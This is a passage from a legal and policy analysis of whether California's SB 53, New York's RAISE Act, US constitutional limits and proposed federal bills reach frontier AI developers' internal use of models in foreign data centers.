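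The separate-company argument can also backfire if the parent trains a model at home and sends the weights to the subsidiary. If the subsidiary is a third party, the parent has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report. If it is not, the subsidiary's use of the model looks like the parent's own internal use. SB 53 doesn't define "third party". It exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a research subsidiary would no doubt rely on that, but the exemption would not fit a subsidiary whose agents mainly write product code.

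California's regulators cannot settle the question with a rule. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only about which federal incident-reporting standards can replace the state's own. But by January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions, including "frontier developer". It could propose covering models trained by an affiliate, though the legislature would have to make the change.

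### New York's scope clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had little in common with California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In an accompanying memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the amended law as a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's but kept several New York provisions.

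Hochul signed the amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. As Cooley explains, the amendments removed an annual independent audit and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The remaining duties on internal use closely match California's, but New York's law is stricter in a few details. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, the regulator must agree to any alternative to quarterly summaries, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

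The main difference is the scope clause in New York's act, which covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" within the state. The clause applies to each model rather than to the company, so the act can cover some of a California developer's models and not others.

The words "in part" make the connection fairly easy to establish. If a researcher in Manhattan writes code for a training run, the developer has arguably developed the model partly in New York, even if every chip is in Malaysia. Offering the model to customers in New York would count as deploying it there.

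Once a model falls within the scope clause, the act's duties are not limited to events in New York. The quarterly summary covers internal use of the developer's frontier models and does not mention location. A developer that sells a model in New York therefore brings its internal use of that model in Malaysia under the act. But the act does not cover a more capable model that the developer never releases, provided no one develops or operates it in New York.

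"Operating" is the hardest of the three verbs to interpret because the act doesn't define it. A model could operate only where the chips are, or also where people give it instructions. The definition of an AI model supports the narrower reading, because it describes a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and that inference runs on the chips.

Another section supports the wider view. It prohibits a large developer from operating a model "in whole or in part in New York" without first filing a disclosure statement. The developer is the one operating the model in that section, and a company acts through its staff, so an engineer who directs a group of agents from a desk in New York is operating the model there in the ordinary sense of "operating". The phrase "in part" also covers more cases under the wider view, since most data centers are entirely inside or entirely outside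 New York.

### A London conspiracy and a New York office

New York courts also have a presumption against extraterritoriality. In the New York Court of Appeals case *Global Reins. Corp.-U.S. Branch v Equitas Ltd* (2012), the New York branch of a German reinsurer had bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. These underwriters had competed for business partly by paying claims without much argument. Facing enormous losses, they handed their older claims to a single new company, Equitas, which had no new business to attract and was much stricter about paying. The branch sued under New York's antitrust law.

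The court dismissed the claim. The branch had not shown that the underwriters had enough power in the worldwide market, and New York's antitrust law did not cover the London arrangement in any case. The loss had reached New York only because the branch's office was there. The court wrote that the law could cover a purely foreign conspiracy only if there were "a very close nexus" between the conspiracy and harm to competition in New York.

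Several differences from the Equitas case help New York's AI regulator. Unlike the RAISE Act, the antitrust law had no clause accepting a partial connection to the state. The court was also reluctant to let a state antitrust law reach further than Congress had allowed for federal antitrust law. And a developer whose New York staff direct a model does some of the work in the state, whereas Equitas did everything in London.

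The case is a more serious obstacle if staff in New York only receive finished output. An analyst in Manhattan who reads a report written by a model in Malaysia is in much the same position as the reinsurer's branch, since the report reaches New York only because the analyst's office is there. A court could easily conclude that no part of the model was operating in the state.

### Registration, groups and rules

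New York's disclosure statement gives the state a register of the large developers it regulates, which California lacks. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to list models or data centers, so it would not reveal an internal model running abroad. However, a developer must renew it every two years and whenever ownership of the frontier model changes. If the developer transferred a covered model to a Malaysian subsidiary, it would have to file again, which might alert the regulator. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

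A subsidiary is also less useful for avoiding New York's act. The New York State Senate bill defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53 does not define the word. New York could therefore treat a parent and subsidiary working on one research program as a single frontier developer. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes earlier language in the act that let regulators disregard the legal separation between companies if a developer had structured itself in bad faith. The amended act omits this language, and a developer would argue that lawmakers dropped it deliberately.

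The regulator, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can settle some of these questions by making rules to implement the act, and it may also consider additional reporting requirements. It could define "operating", for example, or require developers to list their internal models and where they run. But it could not add models with no connection to New York, because the scope clause also limits the rules. Cooley notes that the office's rules may create further differences from California's law, and that the department already has experience with reports of cyber incidents.

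Developers don't have to comply with the New York act until January 1, 2027, so the state cannot bring a case under it over conduct in 2026. SB 53 has been in force all year, but its quarterly summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check whether developers include foreign data centers in them. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports with anonymized information about incidents, but these reports may not show where a model was running.

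### The four cases under both laws

The table assumes that the developer is headquartered in California and large enough to owe all the duties.

| Case | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Very likely applies | Applies only if the model has a separate New York connection |
| Foreign affiliate | Applies to the parent if it "initiated" the training; otherwise doubtful | Does not apply without a New York connection |
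| Shared output | Likely applies | Likely applies if New York staff direct the model; doubtful if they only read its output |
| Later release | Likely applies from the start of training | Applies from release in New York |

Moving the computers elsewhere gains a developer very little if its staff use the model remotely from California, because both the use and any failure to report would still happen there. New York's act might cover the same work if a colleague in Manhattan helped to train the model, or if the developer sells the model to New York customers. Without such a connection to New York, the act does not apply.

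The two laws leave different gaps for foreign affiliates. SB 53 has no territorial clause, but the parent may not count as the developer of a foreign subsidiary's model. New York's act may treat the whole group as the developer, but the model has no connection with the state. If the subsidiary sends the parent training data generated by its model, and the parent uses it to train a successor with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would cover the successor in the ordinary way.

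A developer could distill its foreign model into a smaller one and use the smaller model in New York or California without either law covering it, as long as training it took no more than 10^26 operations. Distillation means training a new model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The original RAISE Act covered any model made this way from a frontier model, but the amended act and SB 53 do not.

In the shared-output case, New York would have to look at what its residents do with the model. Residents who direct agents are probably operating it, while those who only read a weekly report probably are not. An agent that changes code on a New York server with no one there directing it falls between the two. The act defines models partly by their ability to influence "virtual environments", so the regulator could argue that the model operates where it makes the change. These distinctions matter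 little under SB 53, because a California developer's summary also covers internal use by its staff in New York and Dublin. If the developer were based in New York, California would have a much weaker claim.

In California, the developer owes summaries and incident reports before release, so releasing the model later adds only the transparency report. New York's scope clause is in the present tense, so a model developed and used entirely outside the state comes under the act only when New York customers gain access. The transparency report must then summarize the developer's assessments of the model's catastrophic risks, which could reveal something about the earlier months. But New York would receive no quarterly summaries for that period, which would have included two if internal use lasted six months, as GPT-4's did.

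## Constitutional limits on state rules about conduct abroad

Even if SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers a workload in Malaysia, the developer could argue that the US Constitution does not let a state regulate that workload. States may not unduly burden trade across state or national borders, or interfere with federal foreign policy. The First Amendment also limits their power to make companies describe risks. The main precedents concern pork, shipping containers, bank taxes and Holocaust-era insurance, so a court would have to apply them to AI by analogy.

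### Trade between the states

The Commerce Clause of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade with other countries and among the states. It does not mention any limit on the states, but the Supreme Court has long held that it contains an unwritten "negative command", as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* explains. This command, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, bars some state laws even when Congress has not legislated on the subject.

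The main purpose of the dormant Commerce Clause is to prevent protectionism. A state law that favors local businesses over competitors from elsewhere is almost always invalid. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act treats local developers better than developers from other states.

A law that treats everyone alike can still be invalid if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although the company already had a packing plant just across the border in California. The company would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000, and Arizona's only reason for the order was to have the state credited for the quality of the melons.

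Some lawyers read the Supreme Court's cases as also invalidating any state law whose practical effect was to control business outside the state. That reading would have been a developer's best argument against having to report on a Malaysian data center, but the Court rejected it in 2023.

### Pork from other states

In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from pigs raised in close confinement. Farmers must give breeding pigs enough room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around. According to Midpage's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, California imports most of its pork, so most of the cost falls on farms in other states. Two farming associations sued.

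In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the associations conceded that Proposition 12 placed the same burdens on Californian farmers as on everyone else. They instead asked the U.S. Supreme Court for what it called an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere. All nine Justices rejected the proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, found no such rule in the earlier cases, which had all involved protectionism. In one of them, New York had made liquor distillers promise that their prices in the state were no higher than elsewhere, which took away the cost advantages of out-of-state distillers. Gorsuch also pointed out that many ordinary state laws, including those on income tax and libel, affect behavior in other states.

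The associations also lost their argument that the law's burden on trade was excessive, but the Justices in the majority disagreed about why. Some thought the associations had not alleged a substantial burden. Others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Six of the nine Justices still accepted that courts may strike down an evenhanded law because of its burden on trade. Denning (2023), a law professor, subtitled an article on the case "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause".

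The extraterritoriality doctrine may still limit some state laws. In a footnote in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Justice Gorsuch distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. His example was the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which let the state block a takeover offer even if none of the target company's shareholders lived in Illinois.

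A California law required sellers who lived in the state to pay the artist 5 percent of the price when they resold a work of art, even if the sale took place in New York. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, struck down the part covering sales in other states, even though the seller's home connected those sales to California. The court relied on cases that the Supreme Court has since read more narrowly, so the decision's reasoning may not fully hold. A developer could still cite it to argue that having a headquarters in San Francisco does not let California regulate everything the company does elsewhere.

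A reporting duty should pass these tests fairly easily, because the developer can still run any model it likes in Malaysia, and writing a quarterly summary costs very little compared with running a data center.

A rule on how developers run a model would be more vulnerable than a reporting duty. Suppose California made developers wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and applied this rule to a data center in Malaysia. Proposition 12 concerned meat that people in California would buy, whereas a model that always stays internal never reaches a Californian customer. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework falls between these two kinds of rule, because it can control what happens at a foreign site but the developer writes the framework itself.

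The developer's connection to the state also matters. California would have a weak case for applying SB 53 to a Paris company with no staff, customers or other business in the state. The company could cite both the footnote in the pork case and the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires a state to have a significant connection to any dispute to which it applies its law. New York's act largely avoids this problem because it covers only models with some link to New York.

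### Trade with other countries

The pork case concerned farms in other states. The Supreme Court looks more closely at state laws that affect foreign trade, on the theory that the country should have a single trade policy.

In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a county property tax on shipping containers. Japanese companies owned the containers, used them only in international trade and already paid property tax on them in Japan. The Court held that the tax created a risk of double taxation and could prevent the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. Japan did not tax American containers in this way, so it might have retaliated against the United States as a whole over the county's tax.

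The Court was more lenient in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). California added up the worldwide income of a company's corporate group and taxed a share based on how much of the group's property, payroll and sales was in the state. Barclays, a British bank, objected that it had to collect accounts from affiliates worldwide and convert them to California's rules. The Court upheld the method even though foreign governments had complained and federal officials had at times opposed it. Congress had repeatedly considered banning the method but had not done so, and the Court held that executive policy statements without the force of law could not make the tax unconstitutional.

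*Barclays* supports a state's demand for reports on foreign AI work. California had, in effect, made a company gather information from its foreign affiliates, and the cost of doing so did not invalidate the tax. The state had also accepted reasonable approximations where exact figures were hard to obtain. The closest equivalent to double taxation would be a requirement to file similar reports in California, New York and Europe, but filing more than one report on the same model is a much smaller problem than being taxed twice on the same container. A developer would have a better argument if the host country's law prohibited it from disclosing what California demanded.

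### The Holocaust insurance case

A state law that only requires disclosure can still be unconstitutional. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe, including those sold by their affiliates.

Many European Jews had bought life insurance before the Second World War. The Nazis confiscated the value of many policies, and after the war insurers often refused to pay survivors and heirs, who might have no policy document or death certificate. In 1999, California passed the Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act, which required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose details of every policy that it, or any related company, had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. California would put the information in a public registry, and an insurer that refused to comply would lose its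 state license.

Meanwhile, the federal government was negotiating with European governments. In 2000, President Bill Clinton agreed with Germany that its government and companies would put 10 billion marks into a compensation foundation. In return, the United States promised to tell American courts that its foreign policy interests favored using the foundation instead of lawsuits, and to try to persuade the states to respect this arrangement. A voluntary international commission, which included insurers, would handle insurance claims and negotiate over the publication of policyholders' names. The United States made similar agreements with Austria and France.

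Stuart Eizenstat, a senior Treasury official, warned California that its law threatened these arrangements. The state's insurance commissioner said he would enforce the law anyway, and insurers sued.

The Court ruled five to four for the insurers. Justice David Souter conceded that none of the agreements expressly overrode state disclosure laws. But he found that they represented a consistent presidential policy of getting insurers to cooperate voluntarily, and that California undermined this policy by threatening to revoke their licenses. He wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". He also considered California's own interest weak compared with the national one.

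In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg stressed that California had only asked for information and had not decided whether anyone should be paid. The agreements did not mention disclosure laws, and in her view statements by officials such as Eizenstat could not make up for that omission.

Later rulings differ in how much they limit states. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court described this line of cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents make agreements to settle civil claims. But in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide without finding that it conflicted with a specific agreement. The court held that California had gone outside the normal business of a state by taking a position on a foreign policy question.

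### Worldwide climate reports

In 2023, California passed two climate laws that require large companies to report on facts and risks outside the state. SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report three kinds of greenhouse gas emissions. "Scope 1" emissions come from sources the company owns or directly controls, and "Scope 2" emissions come from the energy it buys. The law counts both "regardless of location". "Scope 3" emissions come from elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a supplier's factory or a customer's use of a product.

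SB 261 has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million. It requires companies to report publicly every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them and what they are doing about those risks. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

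The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws in 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they argued that the laws violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, that the federal Clean Air Act overrode the laws, and that the laws unduly burdened interstate commerce.

In February 2025, Otis Wright, a federal trial judge, rejected all the challenges except the First Amendment one. The groups had argued that California was trying to reduce emissions worldwide by shaming companies into action. Wright answered in the *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) that SB 261 did not regulate emissions in California or anywhere else, because a company could comply by disclosing its risks without reducing its emissions. He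 also found no discrimination against other states. Citing a Ninth Circuit ruling in the United Airlines dispute over wage statements, he held that higher compliance costs alone are not a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

The groups also argued that SB 261 intruded on foreign affairs. They relied on *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law that led state judges to criticize foreign governments. Wright saw no such criticism in a law that makes companies disclose their own risks. His order does not discuss *Garamendi*, the closer precedent, so it is of limited help to a state facing an argument based on that case.

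Wright dismissed the claims against SB 253 as premature because state regulators had not yet written the detailed rules. He let the groups revise their claim that SB 261 violated the Commerce Clause, but not their claim that federal law overrode it.

The First Amendment claim has been more successful. Wright refused to block either law in August 2025, but the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 that November while it considered an appeal. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel decided that companies must report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions for now, but that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

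The panel treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. These reports contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. Scope 3 reports concern other companies' conduct, and the panel considered them "insufficiently tethered" to the reporting company's own operations and capital transactions (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). SB 261 failed because it makes companies predict uncertain events and judge how climate change should affect their business. The panel considered these predictions and judgments subjective opinions on a contested political subject.

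The ruling is preliminary, and Wright still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without the Scope 3 requirement, and then whether the laws are unconstitutional. The first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due on November 10, the day after the ruling. Any request for the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal was generally due around November 23. The November ruling concerned only speech, so no appeals court has reviewed Wright's decision on commerce and foreign affairs.

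### The closest precedent for an AI report

A duty to report on internal AI use abroad superficially resembles the law in *Garamendi*, since both use penalties to make a company disclose what it, or perhaps an affiliate, does in another country. But the insurers won because California's demand conflicted with a federal policy set out in agreements with foreign governments, and a developer would need to identify a similar agreement about AI. California's interest would also be stronger than in *Garamendi*, because SB 53 concerns future disasters that could happen in California, whereas the insurance law concerned policies sold in Europe more than half a century earlier.

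Without such an agreement, *Barclays* and Wright's decision are better guides. In both cases, companies had to report information from outside the state but could still do business there as they liked. The same is true of quarterly summaries under SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

An international agreement could change this. Suppose the United States agreed with the UAE that only federal officials would oversee what American companies run in Abu Dhabi, and that both governments would keep the details secret. A state that demanded those details from OpenAI could undermine the agreement, and *Garamendi* would then become a strong precedent against the state's demand.

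For a developer with a clear link to the state, the four cases would probably come out as follows.

| Case | Developer's main argument | Likely result for a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Reporting burdens foreign trade | Valid, since the company and the model's users are in California |
| Foreign affiliate | California is regulating a separate foreign company | Probably valid if the parent reports; doubtful if California orders the affiliate to report |
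| Shared output | New York is regulating a model that runs elsewhere | Probably valid if staff in New York direct the model |
| Later release | Selling the model in New York should not bring its foreign use under New York law | Probably valid after release, by analogy with the pork case |

The First Amendment may be a bigger problem for California's law than the location of the conduct. The Ninth Circuit found that requiring climate-risk reports was probably unconstitutional, and a company's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is a similar prediction about uncertain events. California could answer that summaries of these assessments go confidentially to state officials and that developers choose their own methods for assessing risk, but developers must still publish their frameworks. The summaries also do little to inform investors, so California may find it hard to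 defend them as commercial speech.

A duty to report plain facts, such as which models a developer runs in Malaysia and on how many chips, would be easier to defend. It would resemble the Scope 1 requirement, which applies wherever the source is. Information about a rented data center's other customers or security staff would be closer to Scope 3, because it concerns another company. Information about a subsidiary under the parent's direct control would be closer to Scope 1.

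Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appealed to the Ninth Circuit after a trial judge refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A ruling could show how far the climate decision extends to AI companies.

### The federal task force

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says the order is based on the belief that a patchwork of state laws holds back innovation more than a light national standard would. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

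The order also requires the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to do so.

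The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that the department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, when it joined xAI's suit over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The task force therefore had not sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by that date. Court records would show any later challenge to either act.

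The claims in the Colorado suit have little to do with foreign data centers. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring and allowing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI's own complaint included a dormant Commerce Clause claim, but the department's did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Jenner & Block also noted that the Commerce Department had missed its March 11 deadline for publishing the list.

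If the task force challenges SB 53, it will probably have a better chance under the First Amendment than under the Commerce Clause. The pork case makes it hard to attack a law just for its effects elsewhere, while the climate ruling gives the government a recent precedent against compelled risk assessments. A First Amendment victory would also have wider consequences, because California could no longer require those assessments even for models running in San Francisco.

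## Whether federal law governs internal AI use abroad

The dormant Commerce Clause limits the states but not Congress, so a federal statute could regulate a workload in Malaysia more directly than California's or New York's laws can. As of December 2026, however, no federal statute specifically regulates a developer's internal use of its models. AI companies must obey general laws, such as those on fraud and hacking, and several bills would add duties specific to frontier models. It is doubtful how far those duties would apply abroad, because the main bills with published text rely on the words "interstate or foreign commerce", and the Supreme Court has repeatedly found such words too general to extend a statute to other countries.

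### A power Congress has not used

The federal government has come closest to regulating internal work through executive orders. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies training very large models to tell the government about the training and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump has since ordered federal agencies to review new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

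Congress could go much further, because it has constitutional power over commerce with foreign nations and can regulate Americans wherever they are. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American living in France who had ignored orders to come home and testify in a criminal trial. The same principle covers companies incorporated in the United States. Since 1998, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has expressly prohibited American companies from bribing foreign officials even if they act entirely outside the country.

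A Malaysian subsidiary is harder to regulate directly because it is not an American company, but Congress can hold its American parent responsible for the subsidiary's conduct. Due process would still require some connection between the subsidiary and the United States, but American control and American use of the results would probably be enough. The First Amendment applies to Congress as well as the states, so a federal duty to publish risk assessments would face the same objection that the Ninth Circuit accepted in the climate case.

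### How courts read a silent statute

The presumption against extraterritoriality applies to federal statutes as well as state ones. It exists partly to avoid clashes with other countries' laws, but courts apply it even when no clash is likely.

Ali Boureslan, an American citizen born in Lebanon, worked for the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), a Delaware corporation. He moved from Houston to a job in Saudi Arabia in 1980, and the company dismissed him in 1984. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination, alleging that his supervisor had harassed him over his race, religion and national origin.

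In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled, six votes to three, that Title VII did not protect an American working abroad for an American company, though everyone agreed that Congress had the power to protect such a worker. Title VII's definition of commerce included trade between a state and any place outside it, but the Court dismissed this as "boilerplate language" of a kind found in many statutes. Title VII also exempted the employment of foreigners outside the states, which seemed to imply that the law covered Americans there. The Court did not think this was clear enough either.

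Within eight months, Congress changed the law by passing the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which added US citizens working in foreign countries to Title VII's definition of an employee. If an American employer controls a foreign corporation, the law presumes that the employer itself committed any discrimination by that corporation. Control depends on how closely the two companies' operations, management, labor relations and finances are connected. Foreign companies that no American employer controls are exempt, and no employer has to comply if doing so would break the law of the country where the workplace is.

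The presumption can also defeat a claim when much of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. National Australia Bank owned a mortgage company in Florida, whose executives had allegedly overstated the value of its business. The bank wrote off more than $2 billion, and Australians who had bought its shares in Australia sued under American securities law. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court held that the law did not cover their purchases. The law's definition of interstate commerce mentioned trade with foreign countries, but the Court again found this too general to overcome the presumption.

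The investors replied that they were not asking for the law to apply abroad, since the deception had happened in Florida. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that some activity in the United States was not enough to defeat the presumption. The Court looked at the "focus" of the law's fraud provision, meaning what Congress was mainly trying to regulate. It decided that the focus was buying and selling securities, and these investors had bought theirs in Australia.

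*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out this reasoning as a two-step test. A court first looks for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's focus and applies the statute only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

The European Community had accused the tobacco company RJR of helping to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Court found that the federal racketeering law could cover some foreign conduct even without an express statement to that effect. The law incorporates a list of other crimes, some of which, such as killing an American abroad, plainly cover acts in other countries. But the Court separately analyzed the right of private parties to sue and held that it required an injury in the United States. Similarly, one section of a federal AI law could apply abroad while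 another applied only within the United States.

The Court tightened the second step in *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction machinery, had won about $96 million from former distributors in Europe that sold their own products under its brand, mostly outside the United States. Trademark law defines commerce as "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", which is about as broad as Congress could make it. All nine Justices still held that the law did not apply abroad.

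The Justices disagreed about what made a case domestic. Four would have applied the law to foreign sales that were likely to confuse buyers in the United States. The other five required the trademark itself to be used there. In an AI case, a court would therefore look at where the developer engaged in the conduct the law regulates. Harm in the United States could justify a law covering models abroad, but it would not bring those models under a law that does not mention them.

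### Four proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy program to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which uses the same threshold, would give oversight to the Commerce Department. Its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they introduced the bill on July 23 and that the House referred it to two committees, with no later action. Trahan released revisions on November 19, so the sponsors may no longer support all the July wording. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

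The other two proposals are at an earlier stage. The SAFE AI Act is an outline that three House members released on November 19, and Senate leaders were negotiating a separate draft in September.

| Proposal | Internal use | Affiliates | Conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Testing and disclosure duties apply; the ban on deployment does not | Silent | Silent, apart from "interstate or foreign commerce" |
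| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, quarterly summaries, outside assessments and emergency orders all apply | Count toward the size thresholds; emergency orders bind them | Silent, apart from "interstate or foreign commerce" |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Sponsors' announcement gives no terms | Sponsors' announcement gives no terms | Sponsors' announcement gives no terms |
| Senate draft | Reported power to block models concerns their release | No terms reported | No terms reported |

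As Kwon and Casper noted, the deployment ban in the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act does not apply while a model stays in the developer's custody. But the bill also requires participation in its testing program from anyone who designs, produces or owns such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could ask that developer for its code, training data and weights before any release, and refusing would cost the developer at least $1 million a day.

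The main uncertainty is whether a company that builds a model only for its own researchers has built it "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill borrows its definition of such commerce from federal firearms law, which includes commerce between a place in a state and any place outside that state, but excludes commerce between two places in the same state that merely passes through somewhere else. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a request sent from San Francisco to Malaysia if the answer returns to San Francisco. The argument is weak because the computers in Malaysia process the request rather than just relay it, but it shows that a definition written for firearms fits remote computing poorly.

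The FRONTIER Act, a bill, has the most detailed rules on internal use. A large developer would have to publish a framework that includes how it decides whether to use a model internally. Every three months, it would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also lists internal use among the subjects of these reports. A developer would count as large if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over the previous three years.

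Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the government. The organization would report at least every six months, and the bill expressly extends its work to internal use. It could demand records, systems and staff interviews, and the bill puts no geographical limit on these demands. Its reports would have to describe any serious restriction on access, such as a refusal to let it into a foreign data center.

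The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with possible renewal. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The state laws have no comparable rule for distilled models.

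The bill has much less on territory. Its registration rule closely follows New York's. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" without filing a disclosure statement. New York's rule adds "in New York", but the federal version names no place. Under *Aramco* and *Morrison*, courts limit exactly this kind of open-ended rule to the United States, though a government lawyer might argue that naming no place makes it apply everywhere. The statement would have to give the developer's principal place of business and its American offices, but not its foreign data centers.

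The U.S. House of Representatives bill also has a flaw in its definition of an affiliate. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", while SB 53's definition covers both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would exclude a Malaysian company that a developer owned directly but include one that it owned through a Singapore holding company. This looks like an easily fixed drafting mistake, but if it remained, a developer could argue that a directly owned subsidiary's spending did not count toward the thresholds and that an emergency order did not automatically bind the subsidiary.

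The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the word "new" would protect existing laws such as SB 53. Roll Call reported that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under that draft. The July bill has no such time limit.

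If federal law preempted SB 53, California would lose its quarterly summaries of internal use, but the Commerce Department would receive similar ones, and states could opt in to see them. Preemption would weaken the rules on false statements more than the reporting rules. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The FRONTIER Act's general ban covers only statements in the report that accompanies a release, so it would not apply to a press release about a model that stayed internal. Lying in the summaries sent to the Commerce Department would still be risky, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime.

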